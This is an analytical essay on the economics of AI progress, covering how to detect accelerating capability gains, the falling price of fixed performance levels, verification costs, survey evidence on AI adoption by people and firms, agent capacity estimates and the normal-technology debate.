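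The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, and links it to faster releases.

The two statements can both be true, because the index measures the rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about what contributes to it. When ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more effort every year just to keep its pace, and AI could supply that effort without speeding progress up. More frequent releases don't by themselves speed it up either, since a laboratory can divide the same yearly progress among more models. The index is better evidence about the growth rate, because Kavukcuoglu was giving a broad judgement in an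 interview.

DeepMind's and METR's results concern different companies and use different indices, so DeepMind's doesn't refute METR's. Anthropic may also have started using reinforcement learning on a large scale later, or put more compute into experiments. But the contrast shows that the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of research speed. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and AI wrote most of Google's too. Google and METR also explain similar observations differently. Google attributes a score above its trend to compute and investment, while METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

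### Telling a new growth rate from noise

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in a roughly straight line while compute has grown at a steady exponential rate. A single increase in the pace of progress would bend the line once, and it would then continue straight at a steeper slope. A one-time jump would raise the line without changing its slope. If the feedback loop were strong enough for hyperbolic growth, the line would keep curving upwards.

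A rough calculation shows how soon these become distinguishable. The best score has risen about 14 points a year, so a doubling would add another 14. Suppose that individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points and that eight leading models appear each year. To avoid mistaking a jump for acceleration, the slope has to come only from models released after the change:

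| Time since the change | Models | Standard error of the new slope | Doubling, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 17 points a year | 0.8 |
| 6 months | 4 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 months | 6 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

A doubling would therefore stand out after nine months to a year. A rise of 1.4× would take about a year and a half to become as clear as a doubling is after nine months, and a rise of 1.2× could go undetected even longer, including in an index like DeepMind's. These changes are harder to detect in real data, because models share benchmarks and training methods, so their errors are not independent.

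The record of 2026 fits this timetable. In spring, Todd looked at several unusually strong releases and found it too early to tell whether they marked an acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and judged the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress. METR announced the doubling in November, about a year after Anthropic's line began to bend.

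Finding out whether the acceleration compounds will take longer. If the pace doubled only once, Anthropic's score should rise by about the same amount in the next year as in the last. If the pace doubles again over that year, the score should rise by roughly 40% to 50% more than that, which would be clear by late 2027. The extra progress would be evidence that AI research labour was responsible only if compute for experiments had not also grown faster. To check this, companies would have to publish how much compute they use for experiments, which they now keep secret.

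## The falling price of a given level of performance

Most uses of AI don't need the best model. A firm that wants to search its contracts for a particular clause needs a model that is good enough and costs less than the answer is worth. The relevant measure for the firm is price at fixed performance, the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score at a given date. More capable models make new kinds of task possible, often at great expense, but lowering the price of existing abilities does more to bring technical progress into wide use because it makes them worth using on millions of small jobs.

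CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) gives an example from neuroscience. To find out how often researchers reuse the datasets in a public archive, the company needed a model to read about 10,000 papers. At March 2026 prices, this would have cost several thousand dollars. By August, an equally capable model could do it for a little over a hundred dollars, and the company could study the whole collection instead of a sample.

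### Price per token and the cost of the best model

Developers usually charge by the token, so

cost per task = price per token × tokens used

Some invented figures show how differently the various prices can move:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best | $10 | 1,000 | $0.01 |
| This year's small model, equally good | $1 | 1,000 | $0.001 |
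| This year's best | $5 | 20,000 | $0.10 |

The price of a given level of performance has fallen tenfold, and the best model's price per token has halved. However, using the best model now costs ten times as much per task.

Actual prices have followed this pattern. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a million tokens cost $60 with GPT-3 in June 2020 and $0.10 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, or 3.9× a year. But in *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, scores improved about half as fast when they held the cost of the test constant.

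### Epoch AI's price of thought

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the price has fallen about 47% a quarter. After four quarters 0.53⁴, or 7.9%, of the original price remains, which is a fall of about 13× a year. The summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, shows how much the rate varies:

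| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 39–43% | 7× to 10× |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16× to 19× |
| A level of performance just reached | 66% | 75× |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

Roodman and Bye suggest that a company with the only model at a given level of performance can charge a premium until competitors catch up and technical improvements lower the cost.

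Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, reached it for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. This fall is unusually steep. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls 47-fold in 18 months, and even the price of a newly reached level, if it follows the typical slowdown, falls only about a hundredfold in that time.

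Roodman and Bye also say that AI has become cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These ratios make sense only as ratios of logarithmic rates. Dividing 13× by 54, for example, would mean that electricity became more expensive. Converted back, they give:

| Technology | Fall in price per year | Price halves every |
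|---|---|---|
| AI at fixed performance | 13× | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Computing | 1.5× | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1.15× | 4.9 years |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 1.05× | 14.6 years |

The figure for computing agrees with the measured growth in AI chips' performance per dollar. Even the slower rate for AI, 4.7× a year, is faster than the rates for all four. But the comparison covers only a few years for AI, a young technology, and much longer periods for some of the others. Other technologies can match AI's rate for short periods. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, fell about twentyfold in the year to October 2008, when new machines came into use.

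The units also differ, because a kilowatt-hour was the same good in 1873 and 1973, while two models with the same score may not be equally useful. The price of computing is also the price of an input. A fairer counterpart to the price of a benchmark score would be the cost of solving a fixed problem on a computer, which also falls when programmers find better methods.

### Separating hardware, competition and algorithms

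Gundlach and colleagues find a slower fall, of 5× to 10× a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, then fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

where s is the score as a fraction and t the time in years. With the score held constant, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. Their main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

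To separate the causes, they use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The difference between the trend for all models and the trend for open ones then reflects shrinking profit margins on closed models. For hardware, they take Epoch AI's earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. They attribute the rest to algorithms:

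| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Competition (first row divided by second) | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms (what remains) | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The two results for algorithms agree well, but their 90% intervals run from about 1.4× to 8×. "Algorithms" here also covers better training data, distillation and anything else that makes a model cheaper to run, so the figure isn't a direct check on algorithmic efficiency in training. The figure also depends on including only the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open model, the price of a given GPQA score falls just 1.2× a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the estimate is 4.7× a year, but the data are too sparse to rule out the possibility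 that the price didn't fall.

They also find that the price falls faster at higher levels of performance, by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7 for the lowest. This fits Epoch AI's finding that prices fall fastest soon after a level of performance is first reached.

### Why wider price indices fall more slowly

The cheapest adequate model gets cheaper much faster than the market as a whole. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used the list prices of 500 models to estimate how much the price per token fell at constant capability. In natural logarithms, the yearly change from January 2025 to July 2026 was

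change at constant capability = change in average price − value of the added capability

−0.51 = 0.07 − 0.58

The average list price rose by 7% a year, but the models on sale became so much more capable that the price of a given capability fell by about 40%. All of that fall came in 2025, and Zhu finds no further decline in the first seven months of 2026. But CatalystNeuro reports that the lowest price for reaching one fixed level of performance fell from $1.22 to $0.022 per task between February and August. Both results can be true because a single very cheap model can greatly reduce the minimum price while hardly affecting an average over hundreds of models.

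| Source | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, best-value models | 5× to 10× |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Price per token at constant capability, weighted by use | 3.4× |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability, unweighted | 1.7× |
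| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Average price per token that buyers paid | 1.2× |

Developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, so a company that keeps its software on the same model pays roughly the same every year, and gets most of the saving only by switching to a newer one. Buyers who can accept slightly weaker performance can save immediately. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, says mid-tier models offer 90% of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost, though the 90% figure depends on where zero is set on the capability scale.

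### A billion-dollar workload after ten years

Cognitive Industrialization, the prospect that today's AI abilities become a cheap commodity, rests on a projection of these trends. Genewein and colleagues multiply the 1.5× yearly gain from hardware by the 3× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, and round the resulting 4.5× down to 4×. A workload that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost

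$1 billion / 4⁶ = $244,000 after six years

$1 billion / 4⁸ = $15,300 after eight

$1 billion / 4¹⁰ = $954 after ten

The 4× looks like a cautious combination of two independent trends, but Gundlach and colleagues got their 3× by dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the gain from hardware. Multiplying by hardware again largely restores the original price trend, which covers about 20 months. The projection extends it for ten years, and the result is very sensitive to any slowdown:

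| Assumed fall in cost | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year throughout | $980,000 | $954 |
| 3× a year throughout | $4.1 million | $17,000 |
| 2× a year throughout | $31 million | $980,000 |
| 4× a year for five years, then 1.5× from hardware alone | $980,000 | $130,000 |
| 75× a year at first, slowing as Epoch AI observes, but never below 1.5× | $420,000 | $55,000 |

In the last row, the logarithmic rate of decline keeps shrinking by about 40% a year, as it does over the first two years of Epoch AI's figures, until only hardware gains remain. The cost initially falls much faster than 4× a year, but it ends nearly 60 times higher than it would with a steady 4× annual decline.

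Genewein and colleagues imagine a world in which almost anyone could spend a few dollars to launch a run like the one that produced the proof of blowup in the forced Navier–Stokes equations. If the price fell 4× a year, a $10 million run would cost about $10 after a decade. On the path in the last row it would cost about $550, which a small business could afford but few people would spend casually. A large fall in cost is therefore much better supported than any particular price, and only a severe slowdown would keep today's frontier abilities too expensive for ordinary firms.

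### Subsidised prices

AI companies have raised enormous sums from investors and can sell below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on the summary by Roodman and Bye, argues that the price curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses.

Subsidies are unlikely to explain a decline this large. A constant subsidy lowers the price but doesn't change how fast it falls. If developers covered all their costs three years ago and only half of them now, the subsidy accounts for a fall of 1.26× a year. To explain a fall of 13× a year over that period, developers would now have to charge about 1/2,200 of their costs. Prices have also fallen more than fourfold a year for open-weight models, which companies can host without having to recover training costs.

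Subsidies matter more for the price at a given moment. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the promotional launch prices of two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, later went up. If all subsidies ended and prices doubled, that would undo about three months of price declines at a rate of 13× a year, or six months at 4×. This could still be a serious problem for a business whose profits depend on the current price.

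### Test scores and finished work

A cheap model may match an expensive one on a benchmark but do worse on other work, especially if its training data included the benchmark's questions. Zhu examined the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale and found signs consistent with such contamination in six. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models. But when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, removing them reduced the yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%, because a price index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Under Zhu's main method, which allows for errors in the capability estimates, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

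Newer models may also use more tokens for the same job. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues count these tokens, so their results already allow for this, but an index of prices per token doesn't. If buyers pay 17% less per token each year, their cost per task still rises if token use per task grows by more than about 20% a year. Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task had fallen at constant capability. Zhu's result does not refute the 13× estimate, because the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026 and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest.

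The cost of checking is probably the most important objection for everyday use. If each attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and a share p of attempts is acceptable, then with independent attempts and a reliable check

expected cost of an accepted result = (a + c) / p

Suppose that 80% of attempts are acceptable and the AI's cost per attempt falls from $1 to $0.01:

| | AI costs $1 | AI costs $0.01 |
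|---|---|---|
| A person checks for $5 | $7.50 | $6.26 |
| A program checks for $0.01 | $1.26 | $0.025 |

The hundredfold fall in price cuts the total cost by 98% when a program can check the results, but by only 17% when a person has to. With a person checking, free AI would save only one more cent, while raising the share of acceptable attempts to 95% would save about a dollar. Once AI is cheap, a more reliable model can therefore be worth more than a cheaper one.

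If a person spent five minutes checking the model's answer for each of the 10,000 papers in CatalystNeuro's project, the work would take 833 hours and cost far more than the roughly $100 spent on the model. The company could afford to check a sample, but it would have to accept some undetected errors. That may be fine for a study of how often scientists reuse data, but not for a hospital's patient records.

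## Whether cheaper, more capable machines spread through society

Falling prices make AI worth using for more tasks, but people and organisations still have to start using it. Economists call the spread of a technology through a population, an economy or a trade diffusion. The forecast's fifth premise is that better and cheaper machines cause diffusion. This is hard to test because surveys use "adoption" to mean at least four different things. In the United States in 2026, about half of adults had tried an AI tool, about a fifth of adults used one daily, about a quarter of firms used AI in their business, and about a twentieth of working hours were worked with AI.

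### Why diffusion follows an S-curve

New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer non-users remain. One explanation is imitation. In a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, the share of people who have adopted, f, grows at the speed

f′ = (p + q × f) × (1 − f)

Here p is the rate at which people take up the technology on their own, and q is how strongly existing users influence everyone else. If q is much larger than p, growth is slow until there are enough users to imitate.

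An S-curve can also arise without any imitation. A technology is worth more to some people than to others, and each of them adopts it once it costs less than it is worth. Suppose the typical job is worth $1 to the person who wants it done, and about two-thirds of jobs are worth between $0.10 and $10. AI starts at $100 per job and gets ten times cheaper every year:

| Year | AI cost per job | Jobs worth giving to AI | The same, if each job also needs $1 of staff time |
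|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | $10 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | $1 | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | $0.10 | 84% | 48% |
| 4 | $0.01 | 98% | 50% |

If AI is the only cost, an exponential fall in its price takes it from being used for almost no tasks to almost all of them in four years. If each task also requires a dollar of staff time for setup and checking, use levels off at half of tasks, however cheap the AI becomes. How fast AI spreads then depends on costs that don't fall with the price of computing.

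*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. Newer technologies spread faster. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but that the gap in how intensively they use them has widened.

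The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why electricity took decades to transform American factories. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel, but the big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because a factory could then occupy a single storey, arrange its machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. That required new buildings, and few owners would tear down a working factory to get them. Productivity growth in manufacturing surged in the 1920s, and the spread of electric motors could account for about half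 of the acceleration.

### How many people use AI

The share of American adults who have used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About half had used at least one chatbot, and roughly a quarter used one daily. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which covers adults aged 18 to 64, reported that 60.8% were using generative AI in August.

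Surveys of AI use are hard to reconcile. SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans used a chatbot every week in February. In the same month, Pew found that slightly fewer had ever used one. By May, SSRS's weekly figure was 65%. Changes within one survey are therefore more informative than the level in any of them.

The share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Epoch AI's polls with the research company Ipsos, which Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. With 2,000 respondents, the size of Epoch AI's October poll, the 90% interval around 19% would extend about 1.5 points either way, or somewhat more after weighting. The October poll can't directly confirm the trend because its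 highest answer option was "5 or more days", according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

*Rise of the AI refuseniks* (Nield, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a survey by TechRadar's publisher, in which heavy daily use of AI fell 31% in a year and people's concerns included privacy and over-dependence. Epoch AI's result deserves more trust because Epoch recruits respondents by randomly sampling addresses and removes those who say they use a fictitious AI service.

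Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The share was 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" and 14.1% in the rest. The United Arab Emirates led with 64%, while the United States came 24th with 28%. Microsoft infers these shares from data on the use of its own products, and its American figure is about half of what people report in surveys. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found a similar divide in the use of its model Claude. A country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more use per working-age person. As with earlier technologies, use is uneven even though anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot on the day of its release.

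### How many firms use it

Published estimates of the share of businesses using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The best source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about use in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%, so a chart that joins the two series shows a false jump in adoption.

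On the survey's broader question, AI use rose from 17.3% of firms in November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Short-term dips in the survey mean little. In September 2025, Apollo published a chart of the same data that seemed to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison's updated chart shows use rising steadily among firms of every size since the question changed, reaching 40.7% among those with at least 250 employees.

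Other estimates are higher because they ask a different question of different firms:

| Source | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 24.6% | US employers that used AI in the past two weeks |
| Ramp | 55.9% | US businesses in Ramp's payment data that paid for AI that month |
| *Firm Data on AI* | 69% | Firms in four countries, reported by senior executives |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90% | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |

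*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the surveys and notes that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, a payments company, to claim that more than half of all businesses pay for AI. Ramp's sample is too limited to support a claim about all businesses.

Much of the remaining gap comes from counting firms instead of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but these firms employed 32% of workers. Use within firms was also limited, as 57% of those with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

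Firms have become good at predicting their own AI use over the next six months. According to TechInformed's account of a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, firms in late 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use it by spring, and just over 21% did. Planned use is a reasonable short-term forecast, and so far it has pointed to steady rather than explosive growth.

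### How much work is done with it

The share of work done with AI is the measure closest to the forecast, and it is the smallest. According to Harvard University's tracker, 40.5% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026, and this use made up 5.3% of all working hours. Users spent 13% of their own hours with it, or about five hours in a 40-hour week. Respondents estimated that it saved 2.1% of all working time, or roughly 24 minutes for each hour of use.

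Neither figure has risen lately. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts use at work in the same survey at about 41% in November 2025. According to an earlier report from the tracker, workers used AI for 5.7% of their hours in August 2025, which is slightly higher than the share a year later. Surveys of this kind can easily be off by a point or two, but a large increase should have been visible.

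Compared with the other trends in AI, most of these measures grow slowly:

| Measure (United States) | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Adults using AI at least six days a week | 8% to 19%, March to August 2026 | 8× |
| Firms using AI in any function | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to September 2026 | 1.5× |
| Employees using AI at work (Gallup) | 21% to 50%, mid-2023 to early 2026 | 1.4× |
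| Adults who have used ChatGPT | 34% to 44%, 2025 to 2026 | 1.3× |
| Workers using generative AI for work | 41% to 40.5%, November 2025 to August 2026 | None |
| Share of working hours | 5.7% to 5.3%, August 2025 to August 2026 | None |

Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports the Gallup figures. Over similar periods, the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3× a year, its capacity to run agents 4.6×, and the length of software tasks the best models can complete roughly tenfold. The price of a fixed level of performance fell about 13-fold a year. Only near-daily use has grown at a similar pace, and at that rate it would pass 100% of adults within ten months, so its growth must slow soon.

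A share of a population can't grow exponentially for long, so a fairer comparison uses the odds, the share of users divided by the share of non-users. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds grow by a constant factor each year. Among firms in the Census Bureau's survey, the odds have recently grown about 1.65× a year. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by about 2033. That would be very fast for a new technology, though still much slower than the growth in compute. The ceiling may be below 100%, however, and a firm counts as a user even if its only use of AI was one employee drafting one advertisement with a chatbot.

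### How many agents could run

Companies are building enough hardware for far more use than this. In *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the number of AI agents that this hardware could support, up to nearly 2 billion. Li and Bye (2026) summarise the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. It starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because this limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 give a number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300. Multiplying by the number of agents that one such chip can run at the same time gives the population:

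agents = chips × agents per chip

An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those that power programming tools. The chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee. The frontier agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million employees, and the DeepSeek agents as many as about 8 billion. By comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers.

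The estimate assumes that every chip runs agents continuously, with no capacity kept for training or experiments. Data centres may also take longer to open than chips take to ship. If only a fifth of the capacity served paying customers, the frontier range would shrink to 7–34 million agents, and the upper bound to 380 million.

Hours are also a poor guide to output. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* earlier estimated that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million digital workers, but it warns against concluding that 7 million people would lose their jobs, because AI systems can't do every task that people can. Adding more agents doesn't change that. Agents can work much faster than people, so they can produce more in an hour, but if someone has to check each agent's work, a thousand agents may leave an office with more to do.

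Demand is the biggest unknown. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute earned revenue at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion a year at their current pace. Their revenue has recently grown fivefold a year, and even at that rate the leading developers would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

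The chips could support 30 to 60 million agents running Claude Fable 5. If the revenue comes from those agents, each would have to earn about $440,000 a year, or $50 for every hour it runs. A firm might pay that for good programming, but not for summarising routine emails. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, then a year later the same hour would cost about $4. Far more jobs would then be worth giving to an agent, but developers would have to sell 13 times as many hours to earn the same revenue.

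### When lower prices raise demand

Whether customers would buy that many more hours is an old question in economics. In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power found so many new uses. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε:

quantity = constant × price^(−ε)

Spending is price times quantity, so it varies as price^(1 − ε). After a tenfold fall in price:

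| Elasticity | Quantity used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

If AI becomes cheaper because each task takes less compute, the last column also shows how total compute use changes. It rises only if the elasticity is above 1, and this rise is the Jevons effect in the strict sense. If the elasticity is below 1, people use more AI but need fewer chips to run it.

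A fivefold rise in revenue while prices fall looks like a strong Jevons effect, but nobody can read the elasticity off those two trends. If price is the only cause of the growth,

ε = 1 + ln 5 / ln(yearly fall in price)

The elasticity is 1.6 based on Epoch AI's 13-fold fall in the price of fixed performance. It is nearly 10 based on the 1.2-fold fall in the average price that buyers paid per token, which implausibly implies that a 10% price cut would almost triple demand. Elasticity is calculated here as if price alone changed demand, but the models also got better and many firms bought them for the first time.

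Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the short-run response more directly from market data in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* and found an elasticity just above 1. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 13-fold fall in price would raise spending by only about 30%, so most of the fivefold growth must then have had other causes. The response over several years may be larger, because a firm that has redesigned a process around AI can use far more of it than one that has just noticed a lower bill. In that case, the redesign would be as important as the price in explaining the growth.

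### Whether use follows price or capability

Price can't be the main obstacle for most individuals, since the popular chatbots have free versions and about half of American adults had never used one as of early 2026. Bank data show that only 2% to 3% of American households pay for a subscription (Illingworth, 2026, *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*). Falling costs indirectly help people who use the free versions, because developers can afford to offer them better models.

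Better models don't automatically bring in new users. In Gallup's surveys of Generation Z, the share who used AI at least rarely rose only from 79% in 2025 to 81% in 2026 (yegg, 2026, *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*). The share of American workers who used AI for their jobs stayed flat during months when the best models improved unusually quickly.

Once people and firms have started using AI, capability seems to matter more than price for how heavily they use it. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents now use 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans. Much of the agents' total comes from rereading text they have already processed, so the ratio exaggerates the amount of work. Still, few people would have paid for agents when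 they failed at most tasks longer than a few minutes, however cheap the tokens. In Anthropic's 2025 report, businesses that connected Claude to their own software used it more for the costlier kinds of task than for the cheap ones, which suggests that they cared more about what the model could do, and what that was worth, than about the bill.

These are all correlations, and price, capability and publicity have moved together since 2022. An experiment in Denmark comes closer to isolating a cause. In *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations and told a random group how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their jobs. The workers changed their beliefs and said they intended to use it more, but hardly any more of them did. Many named employers' restrictions and a need for training as obstacles. In the pair's later survey,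 83% of workers used chatbots if their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% if not. (Employers probably encourage AI most where it is most useful, so encouragement can't take credit for the whole difference.)

The experiment changed only what people believed about the model, and the chatbot it used is now very old. People who weren't persuaded by a promise of saving minutes might use a tool that finishes a week of work. But the experiment shows that workers can know about a useful tool, have free access to it and still not use it, which a theory based only on price and capability can't explain.

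### The case for a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor base *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on the gap between what a tool can do and what people do with it. They distinguish the invention of new methods, such as better models, from the development of products and from adoption. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption is limited by how fast people change their habits and organisations change their structures and rules. They expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades.

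Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals, banks and courts have learned from failures like this to test new systems slowly, and the law often requires them to. A better benchmark score doesn't shorten a clinical trial or settle who is liable for a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some knowledge comes only from using a system in the real world, and that safety limits how fast people can gain it, as the long road trials of self-driving cars illustrate.

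Recent data support much of this. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They predicted that it would raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years. In the Census Bureau's survey in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms likewise said that AI had not changed their number of employees, a slightly higher share than two years earlier, when far fewer firms used it.

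The Census Bureau's data also closely parallel David's account of the electric motor. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms which had built AI into many business functions, and invested in their operations to do so, were more likely to have reduced employment. Once the researchers controlled for this, workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no clear link with job cuts. Giving an employee a chatbot is like using a large motor to turn the old shafts, in that it is useful but has little effect on how the business runs. The normal-technology view predicts this pattern, though it is only a correlation, and job cuts are not the same as higher productivity.

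### Faster distribution and agents that install themselves

Software, though, doesn't need a new building. According to the tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of American workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Workers also don't have to wait for their employers to adopt it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers used AI in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Subscribers get better models without buying or installing anything, so new capabilities can reach existing users in a day. Near-daily use doubled within months, which suggests how quickly better models can change behaviour.

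Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer, which is that comparisons with the computer count users and ignore how much each person uses the technology. Buying a computer in 1985 was a serious commitment, while trying a chatbot takes a minute. Instant distribution explains why so many people have tried AI so soon. But the share of working hours spent using AI stayed flat for a year in which it was just as easy to get, which strengthens their point.

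A stronger reply is that capable agents may do the work of adoption themselves. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an agent can connect a model to a firm's old databases, rewrite incompatible software, draft training material and write tests. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Firms often put off jobs like this for years because they are expensive and risky. If agents make them cheap, the dollar of staff time in the earlier table also starts to fall, which raises the ceiling on use.

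People have already begun to give work to AI of their own accord. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five American workers in a survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos said AI now does tasks they once gave to a colleague or contractor. New companies can also avoid the reorganisation by designing their work around AI from the start. Yotzov and colleagues find higher AI use among younger firms. If these firms take customers from older rivals, AI can spread even if the older firms never change.

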